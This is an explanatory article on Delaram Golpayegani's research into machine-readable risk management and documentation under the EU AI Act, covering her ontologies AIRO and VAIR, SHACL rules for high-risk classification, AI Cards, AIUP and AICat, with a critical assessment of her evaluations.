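# Delaram Golpayegani and her research on machine-readable AI risk management for the EU AI Act

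## Her training, her collaborators and the problem she took up

Delaram Golpayegani is a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, where she works in the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for AI and digital content. Her research concerns the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that sells exam-marking software, for instance, must document the software's purpose, the harm it could do and what the company has done about that harm, and authorities may later want to see these records. Golpayegani builds vocabularies and tools that let computers read, compare and check them.

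Trinity College Dublin lists Delaram Golpayegani as a research fellow, and the ADAPT Centre lists her as a "postdoc researcher", which is probably the same job. She received her PhD from Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics in 2025 with the thesis *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists two earlier papers under her name, both on e-government in Iran. The 2017 paper, written with Shams Aliee, Bagheriasl and others, covers a common plan for the IT of Iranian public agencies and lists her affiliation as Shahid Beheshti University. The 2018 paper proposes a way to classify public services, so she had some experience classifying administrative material before she came to Dublin.

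### The fellowship and the supervisors

A Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for training researchers, paid for Golpayegani's doctorate. It came through PROTECT, a network of institutions that train doctoral students together. PROTECT began in August 2019 with a budget of about €3.7 million, according to the ADAPT Centre's *PROTECT*, and recruited 14 doctoral researchers in law, philosophy and computer science.

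CORDIS's *Protecting Personal Data Amidst Big Data Innovation*, the EU's summary of the project, explains that the three disciplines work differently. The lawyers read legislation and judgments for gaps and inconsistencies. The ethicists start from case studies of particular technologies and use them to build policy frameworks. The knowledge engineers, including Golpayegani, collect what experts know about a field, list the questions a model of the field must answer, and write the model in a form software can use.

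PROTECT focused on personal data and started before the AI Act existed, but Golpayegani still worked on AI. The PROTECT website lists a first version, dated 2020, of a model she made with another fellow, Rana Saniei. It represents the concepts in the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, a voluntary checklist for developers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and she could then work on a binding law instead.

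Dave Lewis, who led PROTECT, was her main supervisor. Trinity College Dublin describes his field as open semantic models for trustworthy AI and data governance. He has spent much of his career on technical standards, at first for software that processes language. Declan O'Sullivan, a co-supervisor, works on data integration, which means combining datasets that different people built for different purposes. His projects include a digital reconstruction of the Irish public records that burned in 1922, with a database that links the surviving copies, according to Trinity's *Professor Declan O'Sullivan*.

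The earlier work of her other co-supervisor, Harshvardhan J. Pandit, looks most like hers. O'Sullivan had also supervised Pandit, whose 2020 Trinity thesis used web standards to describe consent and the handling of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr. Harshvardhan Pandit* lists his publications with Lewis, O'Sullivan and others. In 2018 they published the GDPR's text as linked data and tried out automatic compliance checks on records of data processing, and in 2019 they published a formal model of consent. Pandit was also first author of the 2019 report on the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a shared list of data protection terms maintained by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Golpayegani later joined that group. Her plan for the AI Act follows much the same steps, from legal text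 to formal model to automatic checks. Much of the method was therefore ready when she started, but the law and the notion of risk at its centre were new.

### A seat on the standards committees

Golpayegani has also sat on the committees that write AI standards, as a member sent by the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). She has belonged to the European committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, since its creation in 2021, and takes part in the international one, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In 2023 she won a Standards + Innovation Award after NSAI nominated her. According to the ADAPT Centre, the award goes to people who bring their research results into standardisation, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC in 34 European countries make the nominations.

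Golpayegani's thesis relies heavily on standards from SC 42. She knows these documents as an insider and has some stake in their success. She discloses her JTC 21 membership in a footnote.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes, but its basic scheme is fairly simple. It bans some uses of AI and allows high-risk systems only if they meet a set of requirements. Certain systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and most of the rest are covered only by voluntary codes. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

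A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers; Annex I lists those laws, which deal with things like toys, lifts and medical devices. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
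- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Whether an AI system is high-risk under Annex III depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its maker has in mind, including the context and conditions of that use. A text-ranking program could be harmless when it sorts newsletters but high-risk when it sorts job applications.

Most duties belong to the provider, the firm that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. The provider must determine whether the system is high-risk and, if it is, run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use (Article 9) and write technical documentation (Article 11). The system then needs a conformity assessment, which the provider often does itself but for some systems must leave to an outside body. The system may carry the CE mark and go on sale only after this assessment,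 and providers of most Annex III systems must also enter them in an EU database (Article 49). The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties, though some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights. If harm appears later, authorities can demand corrections, take the system off the market and impose fines. This paragraph describes the law as the EU adopted it in 2024, before the amendments of 2026.

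### The missing standards

The Act deliberately says little about how to do any of this. EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it has met the relevant requirement. Lewis points out in *AI Act, Interoperability and the Semantic Web* that the provider is still responsible, and that the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

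When Golpayegani began, the Commission had not yet requested these standards. It circulated a draft request in December 2022 and made it official in May 2023, asking for standards in ten areas, including risk management, by April 2025. None had become a harmonised standard by the time she finished her thesis. The law was also changing, and she counts seven official versions of the text between April 2021 and July 2024.

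She worked around the gap by using international standards that she thought Europe might adopt. The main ones are ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work as a whole. She left out the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, because she judged that political reasons made the EU unlikely to harmonise it.

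This approach was not certain to work, and Golpayegani acknowledges that earlier research had found the ISO/IEC standards insufficient for the Act. The first problem is that the Act and the standards define "risk" differently. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people. The ISO standards define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and the objectives are mostly the organisation's. Golpayegani argues that the two converge in practice, since a provider whose system hurts people faces penalties and a damaged reputation. That seems right for harms that come to light. The argument is weaker for a rejected job applicant who never learns that software made the decision, because the firm faces no penalty or reputational damage for a harm that nobody traces. She does not rely on this argument alone,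 though. Her own definition of AI risk counts only harms, and it separates the consequences for a system or operation from the impacts on people.

### Facts that software can read

The tools she chose come from the Semantic Web, a set of open W3C standards for publishing data whose meaning software can process. The basic one is RDF, a way of writing facts as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Take an imaginary CV-screening tool called ShortList:

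- ShortList – has purpose – ranking job applicants
- ShortList – has provider – Acme Software
- ShortList – has risk – unfair rejection of older applicants

Real RDF data uses web addresses in place of most of these names, so that two organisations can be sure they mean the same ShortList. Suppose a bank publishes its own statement that it deploys ShortList. A program can join that statement to Acme's three without anyone redesigning a database. Many statements linked this way form a knowledge graph.

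The graph does not yet define its terms. An ontology does this with a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations that can hold between them. In this example, it might specify that "has provider" connects an AI system to an organisation, and that ranking job applicants is one way of evaluating candidates. A search for all systems that evaluate candidates will then find ShortList, even though nobody wrote that ShortList evaluates candidates. This is useful for a law like the AI Act, whose annexes use general terms while companies describe their products in specific ones.

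Two more W3C languages are used in practice. SPARQL queries RDF data, and SHACL checks whether the data meets stated conditions, for example that every AI system has at least one provider. SHACL is needed because an ontology on its own treats a missing fact as unknown, while an auditor usually wants to treat it as a fault. Neither language can be used to determine whether ShortList rejects older applicants unfairly, so somebody has to test for that and record the result.

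### The case for machine-readable compliance

In the opening chapter of her thesis, Golpayegani gives three practical reasons why a regulator or a firm might want machine-readable records instead of Word documents. There is a lot of information to record about the system, its parts, its context and its risks. This information goes out of date quickly because AI systems and their components change. Suppliers also have to share it with providers, providers with deployers, and all of them with authorities.

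In slides from 2024, Lewis lists the Irish bodies responsible for products that already fall under EU safety law. Among others, the Health and Safety Authority deals with lifts and machinery, the Health Products Regulatory Authority with medical devices, and ComReg with radio equipment. Each of the EU's 27 member states has its own arrangement. If every file is a long document in its own format, someone has to read two files in full to compare two systems.

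She also finds support in the Act. Article 71 requires the information in the EU database to be machine-readable. Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to develop an automated tool to help deployers with their fundamental rights assessments. The Commission can also amend annexes without reopening the whole law, which favours tools that are easy to update.

These provisions support machine-readable data in general more than the Semantic Web in particular. Article 71 covers only the database, not the much larger technical documentation, and a well-designed spreadsheet is machine-readable too. For the Semantic Web itself, she argues that its standards are open and form one family that covers querying, checking and cataloguing, that governments already publish data with them, and that researchers have applied them to the GDPR. Her supervisors did some of that GDPR research. The research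 shows that the approach can work, but not whether companies would choose it over something simpler.

In her thesis, Golpayegani asks to what extent Semantic Web technologies can make it easier to comply with the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and registration. She split the work into four tasks: analysing the Act to find out what information it requires, designing an ontology to hold that information, building compliance tools on top of the ontology, and devising a short summary format for people who will not read the full documentation. The ontology became AIRO (the AI Risk Ontology), with its companion vocabulary VAIR, and she named the summary format AI Cards.

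Golpayegani set a fairly narrow scope for her thesis, which deals mainly with providers and leaves the fundamental rights assessment to deployers. It offers a way to record the results of methods for finding or reducing risk, such as tests for bias or robustness, but not the methods themselves. A provider could therefore use her tools to document poor risk management in a complete and well-structured way, although a reader might then spot the weakness sooner.

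The thesis also leaves out general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no obligations for them, but lawmakers added some during the negotiations, largely in response to advances in large language models. Golpayegani judged that these rules follow a different logic from the product-safety law on which the rest of the Act is based. Outside the thesis, she took part in drafting the AI Office's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

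## 2021 to 2023: an ontology of AI risk and a test for high-risk systems

Golpayegani's first publications on the AI Act came out in 2022. One of them, written with Pandit and Lewis, compared the activities set out in three documents that a European AI developer might have to follow, to see where they corresponded: the Commission's proposed Act, the EU's voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a draft of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Golpayegani also sent the European standards committee a mapping between the checklist and the draft standard.

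Another paper introduced the Health AI Risk Taxonomy (HART), a catalogue of the risks of using AI in health care. She made it with four other PROTECT fellows, in a team of one legal researcher, two technology ethicists and two knowledge engineers. They drew the risks from real incidents in the AIAAIC repository, an open collection of AI failures and controversies that the media have covered. HART extends AIRO, the general ontology she published the same year, which most of her later work depends on.

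### The two halves of AIRO

People who design an ontology usually start by writing down the questions it must be able to answer, called competency questions. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis had two main sets for *AIRO*. The first covers the information needed to tell whether a system is high-risk, and the second covers what the system's technical documentation must contain.

One half of AIRO describes an AI system in use. It has classes for the system's purpose, the sector and kind of place where people use it, its technical capability, its components and the form in which it reaches the market. Other classes cover the parties involved, such as the provider, the deployer and the AI subject, meaning anyone the system is used on or affects. The other half of AIRO describes risk. A single relation, "has risk", connects the two halves by linking the whole system or one of its components to a risk.

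The risk half works as a chain. One of the paper's examples is Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered driver. A driver whom the software failed to recognise twice in a row lost the contract, along with the driver and vehicle licences. The paper records the case like this:

- **Risk source:** bias in the training of the algorithm
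- **Risk:** inaccuracy in identifying Black, Asian and minority ethnic drivers
- **Consequence:** the system fails to identify some of these drivers
- **Impact:** unfair dismissal, in the area of non-discrimination
- **Control:** manual review

A control is any measure that detects, reduces or removes a problem, and can apply at any link of the chain. For example, better training data acts on the risk source, while a manual review catches the error after the software makes it.

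A system can have several chains. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again by the same person, and the score helps determine whether she gets police protection. The data come from a questionnaire that victims answer when they file a report. Poor answers can lead to an inaccurate prediction, which can leave a victim unprotected, and she may then be assaulted. As a control, officers can raise the score. However, an external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. Golpayegani and colleagues therefore record a second risk, automation bias, with the consequence that nobody corrects a score that is too low. Their sources gave no control for this risk, so that field is empty. An auditor can see from the empty field that nothing protects the first control against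 automation bias.

### Her definition of risk

Risk means the probability and severity of harm in the Act, but the effect of uncertainty on objectives in ISO 31073, ISO's risk vocabulary. Golpayegani had to reconcile the two, so in AIRO she treats AI risk as uncertainty about an AI system that could lead to harm. She describes each risk by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

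This roughly combines ISO's structure with the Act's subject matter. The idea of uncertainty and the breakdown of a risk into sources, consequences and likelihood both come from ISO. She left out positive effects because the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. She kept the Act's probability and severity but did not think they were enough, since they do not show where a harm comes from or who suffers it.

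The distinction between consequence and impact matters most here. ISO defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives, so it need not involve anyone outside the firm. AIRO keeps the ISO term for the direct outcome and adds "impact" for what that outcome does to individuals, groups, society or the environment. If Uber's security check fails to match a driver's face, the consequence is an error in the check, and the impact can be that the driver loses their job. A risk register that follows ISO closely could record only the consequence, but the Act is concerned with the impact. A provider can still leave the impact field blank, though a SHACL check could reject a record that does so.

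### Why VAIR became a separate vocabulary

The first published version of AIRO was a single file with 276 classes and 45 object properties (relations between two things). It included 76 purposes and 47 risk sources. As new drafts of the Act and new ISO standards appeared, the general classes hardly changed, but the specific entries under them did. The file also became harder to manage and reuse.

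Golpayegani therefore moved the specific entries into VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, and kept AIRO as a small core. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that AIRO has 56 classes and 61 object properties, and VAIR has 402 classes. If the Commission adds a use to Annex III, she can usually add a few entries to VAIR and leave AIRO unchanged. Others can also build a vocabulary for a single sector on AIRO without taking all of VAIR. VAIR still contains some purposes from earlier drafts that are no longer in Annex III, so an entry in VAIR doesn't prove that the law covers that purpose.

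The vocabulary is also uneven, with 118 purposes and 44 risk sources but only 5 impacts and 4 consequences. Golpayegani explains that the documents she worked from contain little about specific AI risks, which also depend heavily on context. She does not see this as much of a limitation, since anyone can add entries. But a provider who opens VAIR for help identifying possible harms will not find much. If every provider invents its own terms for harms, their records also become harder to compare, and comparability was one of the main reasons for a shared vocabulary.

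### Five concepts for Annex III

Annex III describes 25 high-risk uses in its eight areas, each in a sentence or two. For each use, Golpayegani marked by hand the features that seemed to make it high-risk. She then grouped these features and looked for the smallest set needed to distinguish the 25 uses.

The 2022 paper had seven concepts, including the technique a system uses and the environment in which it operates. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) revised the analysis to use five concepts and introduced VAIR. It was presented at FAccT, a major conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The table applies the five concepts to Proctify, an imaginary exam-proctoring system that Golpayegani designed with researchers from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

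| Concept | Question | Proctify |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | In which sector is the system used? | Education |
| Purpose | What is the goal of using it? | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
| Capability | Which technical ability serves that goal? | Facial recognition |
| Deployer | Who uses it under their own authority? | A university |
| AI subject | On whom is it used, or whom does it affect? | Students, and anyone else in the room |

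Proctify analyses a student's webcam video during an online exam. It tracks head pose, gaze direction and points on the face, and a model trained by the provider classifies the behaviour as suspicious or not. If the student looks away or leaves the room, or if someone else joins them, the system alerts a human instructor, who decides what to do.

Point 3(d) of Annex III covers systems for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests, in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels. Proctify matches on domain, purpose and subject, so it is very likely high-risk. Its capability makes no difference because point 3(d) does not specify a technology. A tool that monitored keystrokes instead of faces would also match. For other entries, the capability or the deployer determines whether a system matches, so she needs all five concepts to cover the full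 list.

The fourth concept appears in her papers as both "user" and "deployer". Early drafts of the Act used "user" for the organisation that the final law calls the "deployer", and her papers of 2022 and 2023 also use the term. In everyday language, however, a user is the person who operates something. The 2022 paper names the Spanish interior ministry as VioGén's user, which fits the legal meaning, but it names the driver as the user of Uber's ID check, although the check ran under Uber's authority. AIRO now has separate classes for deployer and user. For Proctify, the deployer is the university and the user is the instructor. The thesis lists "deployer" among the five concepts, but the 2026 paper lists "AI user" again. "Deployer" is the better reading because the rules in her software test for the deployer.

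Golpayegani repeated the analysis on five versions of the Act, from the Commission's 2021 proposal to the final text. The list of uses changed considerably, but she could still describe every use with the same five concepts. This is decent evidence that the structure will still work after future amendments to Annex III, although she judged the fit herself.

The test does not fully apply to the other route to high-risk status, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Golpayegani tried it on the rules for toys and medical devices and had to add a sixth concept, "modality", to distinguish a product from a safety component of a product. She calls the result inconclusive for the rest of Annex I, which she lacked the specialist knowledge to analyse.

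### From a legal clause to a SHACL rule

Once a clause is a combination of five values, a computer can check it. Golpayegani wrote the combinations as SHACL rules. Her worked example in the thesis is point 6(e) of Annex III, on profiling in criminal investigations. In words, the rule requires that the following statements are *not* all true of a system:

- its domain is law enforcement
- its purpose is to detect, investigate or prosecute criminal offences
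- its capability is profiling
- its deployer is a law enforcement authority, someone acting for one, or an EU body
- its AI subject is a natural person

The rule is negated for a practical reason. SHACL produces a detailed report only when data breaks a rule. If the rule required a system to have all five features, every harmless system would produce an error report, and a high-risk one would pass without one. With the negated rule, a high-risk system fails, and the report can include a message that names the clause of Annex III.

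The rule as printed can misclassify systems because SHACL's class check requires every recorded value to match but also accepts a record with no value. A record with all five fields blank would therefore count as high-risk, which errs on the side of caution. The rule could also miss a high-risk system. Proctify's published record lists three purposes: detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, analysing facial behaviour and analysing video. If the rule for point 3(d) has the same form as the one for 6(e), the two extra purposes could let Proctify pass as not high-risk. Requiring at least one purpose to match would fix this.

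Golpayegani also built a free web tool based on these rules. Víctor Rodríguez Doncel guided her work on it and helped arrange her research visit to the Ontology Engineering Group at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. Users choose values for the five concepts from lists taken from VAIR. The tool turns the choices into an RDF description, checks it against the rules and returns a verdict with a short report. Because the tool builds the description itself, it may avoid the problem of extra purposes.

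There are two sets of rules, one for the Council's draft of November 2022 and one for the final Act. Anyone can check the same system against both to see whether a change in the law changes the result. The Commission could do the same before it amends Annex III. She tested each rule with two invented systems, one that should trigger it and one that should not.

Golpayegani notes that the result depends on a correct description of the system. That description can be hard to get right. Suppose a company sells software that measures whether students are paying attention, and teachers also use it during exams. Somebody has to decide whether its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour. The user settles this difficult legal question by picking from a list, and the tool only handles the easier step that follows. It is still useful because it presents the right questions in a fixed order and records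 the answers so that others can challenge them.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system can match Annex III and still not be high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives four situations in which this can apply:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a human has already done
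- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them
- it does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

Golpayegani acknowledges in her thesis that neither the SHACL rules nor the web tool handles any of this. The safest way to read the tool's "high-risk" result is "listed in Annex III, and therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies". If an exemption does apply, the error is on the safe side for the provider, because a company that wrongly treats its system as high-risk only does unnecessary paperwork, while one that wrongly treats it as exempt risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the tool does not help companies work out whether they are exempt, which is probably what many with a listed system most want to know.

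Proctify's provider, for example, might argue that the alarm is only preparatory, since an instructor makes the decision. The argument would probably fail, because software that evaluates a student's behaviour from video is likely to count as profiling. A rule could check for profiling fairly easily, as VAIR already has an entry for it, and could list the four situations as options. But the provider would have to judge whether a task is "narrow" or a risk "significant" before filling in the form. Under the 2024 text, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system, so a version of the tool that recorded the reasons would be useful.

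### How she tested the ontologies

The first test checked AIRO and VAIR against the competency questions. AIRO has a class and a relation for each of the five concepts, and VAIR has all the entries needed for the Annex III rules. Golpayegani did not check whether VAIR is complete for any other purpose. Because she also wrote the questions, the test can show that AIRO and VAIR match her plan, but not whether the plan was right.

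Two automated reasoners also tested for logical contradictions. OOPS!, a scanner for common mistakes in ontologies, found several problems that she fixed and some that she left in place. For example, it flagged relations with no limits on what they can connect, which she had chosen so that AIRO could fit more cases. She could not run the scanner on the final versions for her thesis because the service was offline in September 2024. Another checker, FOOPS!, gave both ontologies full marks for the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. That score does not measure how well an ontology describes AI risk.

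In the most informative test, Golpayegani used AIRO and VAIR to describe three actual cases, Proctify, Uber's ID check and VioGén, chosen to cover different sectors and kinds of harm. They show that the same small set of classes can describe an exam tool, an employment check and a police risk score. In 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues placed Uber's check under both biometric identification and employment, but the thesis mentions only employment, possibly because the final Act excludes systems that merely confirm a person is who they claim to be.

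Three cases cannot show much more than this. She chose all of them because they looked high-risk, so they do not show how often the method would flag a harmless system. She invented Proctify partly to demonstrate the full range of the ontologies, and she relied on public accounts for the other two because she had no access to a provider's internal files. She also did the modelling herself. A stronger test would give the same system to several compliance officers and compare their records, because a shared vocabulary is only useful if different people use it in the same way. Golpayegani acknowledges the small number of examples and points out that real systems with documented compliance did not exist yet and might not for several years.

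## 2023 to 2025: tools for documenting and registering AI systems, and the finished thesis

From 2023, Golpayegani worked mainly on tools for the paperwork that the AI Act requires once a provider has found its system to be high-risk. This paperwork covers managing risks, documenting the system and registering it.

The risk management process (Article 9) must reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level. The provider must write the technical documentation (Article 11) before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents in uneven detail. For example, it requires the provider to explain how it labelled the training data, but on risk management it requires only "a detailed description" of the provider's arrangements.

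The Commission did not request a standard for technical documentation, so Golpayegani used ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 to draw up her own list of what a provider should record about risk management. The list covers the organisation's role, policies, responsibilities and resources; the steps it takes before, during and after operation; and the risks it finds and what it does about them.

Article 49 requires providers of Annex III systems, and public authorities that deploy them, to register in the EU database. An entry is much shorter than the technical documentation and gives the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, and whether and in which countries it is on the market. The public can look up systems such as exam-proctoring tools, but entries for biometrics, law enforcement and migration go into a section closed to the public, and those for critical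 infrastructure go into national registers.

### AI Cards

Technical documentation is long, often confidential and hard to follow for people without a technical background. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a visual summary of one use of an AI system, with a machine-readable version. Earlier formats such as Model Cards, which describe a single AI model, contain little about the setting in which people use a whole system or how its provider manages risk.

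The idea came from conversations with Aphra Kerr at Maynooth University, where Markus Helfert hosted Golpayegani for one of her PROTECT placements. She developed it during another placement, which she spent at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Ispra, Italy, for six weeks. Sven Schade, whom she had met at a conference in 2022, supported her work there. He and his JRC colleagues Isabelle Hupont and Cecilia Panigutti wrote the paper with her and her three supervisors.

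Hupont and Panigutti had both worked on closely related problems. Hupont had designed Use Case Cards, which describe an AI system's purpose so that readers can assess its risk level, but leave out technical details and risk management. Panigutti had co-written the JRC report that criticised the ISO/IEC standards, though the AI Cards paper still uses those standards as a source for what to document.

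Golpayegani also discussed the design with nine JRC experts and revised the card four times in response to feedback. The experts gave their personal opinions, so their involvement is not an endorsement by the Commission.

The final card has nine sections. The examples in the table come from her descriptions of Proctify, the fictional exam-proctoring system, and its fictional provider, AIEduX.

| Section | Contents | Example |
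|---|---|---|
| General information | Version, form, main techniques, provider and developer | Version 1.0.2, software, deep learning, AIEduX |
| Intended use | The five concepts from her high-risk test, plus the kind of place | Detecting prohibited behaviour in university exams |
| Key components | Models, datasets and other parts, with links to their own documentation | A facial analysis toolkit, a dataset and a model |
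| Data processing | What the system does with data, the legal basis and the source | Webcam video, recorded with the student's consent |
| Human involvement | Level of automation, and the part that users and AI subjects play | Partly automated, with an instructor who responds to alarms |
| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, and the types of control | Risk of lower accuracy for darker skin, with bias testing as a control |
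| Quality | Results for qualities such as accuracy and robustness | Precision and recall of the alarms |
| Pre-determined changes | What will change, how often and why | A change of model |
| Compliance and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct | GDPR, ISO/IEC 42001 |

The section on human involvement is unusually detailed. For both users and AI subjects, it records whether their involvement is intended, whether they interact with the system and whether they know about it. A flatmate who walks past the student's webcam, for example, is an unintended subject of Proctify. The section also records how much control people have over the output, such as whether they can opt out of it, challenge it or have it reversed.

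The risk profile is much less detailed. It summarises the risks to health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment, and shows whether the provider has applied certain types of control, such as logging or human monitoring. In the Proctify example, the provider has found that false alarms are more common for students who wear glasses, and that errors are more common for students whose disabilities affect their facial behaviour. The card condenses findings like these into a general rating, so a student with such a disability would need the fuller record to learn about the problem.

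### How queries fill a card

The fuller record is an RDF knowledge graph that uses the terms of AIRO and VAIR. Golpayegani wrote a list of questions for each section of the card, such as "Who is the AI provider?", and SPARQL queries that retrieve the answers from the graph. If a control stops working, the provider can replace its entry and generate the card again.

A SPARQL query is a pattern with blanks. The query for intended use matches every AI system in the graph that has a domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject, and returns the values that fill the blanks. For Proctify, these include "education" for the domain and "university" for the deployer.

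The query printed in the thesis would need some work before a company could rely on it. Proctify's record has three purposes and two AI subjects, so the query returns six rows, one for each combination, and a program has to merge them. If the record had no deployer, the query would return nothing, because the whole pattern has to match. Making the deployer part of the pattern optional, which SPARQL allows, would solve this.

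Other queries return only yes or no. Golpayegani's example checks whether any logging measure addresses a risk that could harm the right to non-discrimination. An auditor could run it on hundreds of records at once, but a "yes" means only that somebody has recorded such a measure.

She also shows how to bring in information from suppliers. A short script follows a link from a system's record to a model's documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and retrieves the model's licence. This could save providers a lot of copying, but only if their suppliers publish structured documentation.

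The card leaves out sensitive details so that people can share it, but it includes the web address of the full machine-readable graph, which may contain them. The provider would have to restrict access to the graph or publish a reduced version, which Golpayegani considers straightforward to produce. The queries cover only part of what Annex IV requires, so a provider that generates a card still has to write the rest of its technical documentation.

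### What 50 people thought of the cards

Golpayegani tested AI Cards in 2024 with an anonymous online survey in three rounds. The 50 respondents were 23 master's students in data protection, law and AI at Dublin City University, 18 members of the ADAPT Centre, and 9 people from industry, policy and standards work. About 30 per cent of the students already held notable positions in companies, public bodies or NGOs.

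Respondents received an explanation of the cards and saw the one for Proctify. They answered questions about their background, the visual card, the machine-readable version and the framework as a whole. The last part of the survey used the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements such as "I find the AI Cards framework unnecessarily complex". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and a formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

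Eighty-six per cent of respondents called the visual card useful or very useful. Most also saw at least some use for the machine-readable version, above all for establishing a common language about AI and its risks. In the student round, 4 of the 23 saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public.

The usability score was less impressive, with a mean of 62.95 and a median of 61.25. Golpayegani calls this fairly good for a picture with no interactive interface, but it is slightly below the usual benchmark of about 68 for an average product. Golpayegani and colleagues had reported a mean of 66.30 for the students alone, which implies roughly 60 for the other 27 respondents. The groups are small, but the lower score among researchers and practitioners is a little worrying. The students tended to agree that people would need technical support to use the cards.

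The comments led to several changes:

- "Rights" became "fundamental rights", after a respondent asked which rights the card meant.
- The data section now gives the legal basis for processing and the source of the data.
- The components section now lists the hardware on which the system runs.
- The card now has a field for the system's entry in the EU database.
- Golpayegani made the field names clearer, since some respondents had trouble with terms and abbreviations.

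She left out many other suggestions because they would have made the card too detailed, and used them as requirements for the ontologies instead. Some of these comments concern problems with the card's basic design that more fields would not fix. A researcher at an EU institution pointed out that a reader can't tell from the card whether the listed measures are relevant or effective. Another respondent objected that the card makes risk look like a "linear, uniform category".

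The survey collected opinions about a finished sample card, so it did not test whether people would read a card correctly. A better test would give some auditors the card and others the full documentation, ask both groups which students Proctify might treat unfairly, and compare their answers and the time they took. The usability scale also normally measures people's experience of a product they have used, but most of these respondents had only seen an example. For some of the statements, they had to guess what other people would think.

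The respondents also did not have to fill in a card. Golpayegani wanted queries to fill in cards automatically, but someone must first create the knowledge graph, which is probably most of the work. She and her co-authors planned tools that would generate cards from existing documents. The choice of respondents may also have improved the result, since 18 came from her own research centre and the final call was for people who already knew the Act.

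### AIUP: stating what a system is for

Providers have to state a system's intended purpose in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the EU database. Golpayegani developed the AI Use Policy profile (AIUP) with Beatriz Esteves, Pandit and Lewis to express this purpose in a form that software can compare. AIUP extends the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C language for permissions, prohibitions and duties. It expresses intended uses as permissions, excluded uses as prohibitions, and conditions of use as duties.

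In her example, AIEduX's policy for its Proctify software permits a customer to deploy it in education to detect prohibited behaviour during tests, with students as the AI subjects. The customer has a duty to train the instructors so that they do not rely too heavily on the alarms. AIEduX could also prohibit using the software to monitor employees.

A university could publish a request in the same format, and software could check whether the offer meets it. Once both sides agree, the policy becomes a record of what each promised, which could help an authority determine who is responsible if something goes wrong. In AIUP, a permission for education in general can also cover a specific kind of education. AIUP does not stop a university from using Proctify for a purpose the policy doesn't permit.

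### AICat: a catalogue of AI systems

AICat is a vocabulary for registries such as the EU database. It builds on the Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT), a W3C standard for describing datasets. European open data portals use an adapted form of DCAT. Golpayegani's main addition lets a catalogue also list AI systems and models and show how they are connected.

Her sample catalogue for AIEduX has three entries: Proctify, the model that classifies behaviour, and the dataset AIEduX used to train the model. Proctify's entry shows that it is available in Italy, and each entry links to a use policy in AIUP. A university in Milan could search several providers' catalogues for proctoring software on the Italian market and see which products share a training dataset.

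The Act does not require providers to register their models in this database, so AICat goes further than the law here. But it leaves out descriptive material that the law covers, such as the system's logic and the summary of the fundamental rights assessment, and it does not distinguish between compulsory and optional fields, because official guidance was lacking.

AICat competes with MLDCAT-AP, another extension of DCAT, which has the support of a Commission programme on data interoperability and already includes information about risks. Golpayegani acknowledges that the Commission might choose MLDCAT-AP for the EU database, although the format would first need to cover whole AI systems as well as models. She suggests combining the two, which seems sensible because a registry format is useful only if the body that runs the registry adopts it.

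AICat was the only one of her tools without a peer-reviewed publication when she finished the thesis. The preprint *Semantic Frameworks to Support Implementation of the EU AI Act* presents AICat, AIUP, the SPARQL queries and the rule-checker for high-risk systems as a single set of tools. The evidence that these tools can be applied still consists of proof-of-concept examples.

### Mapping the Act to international standards

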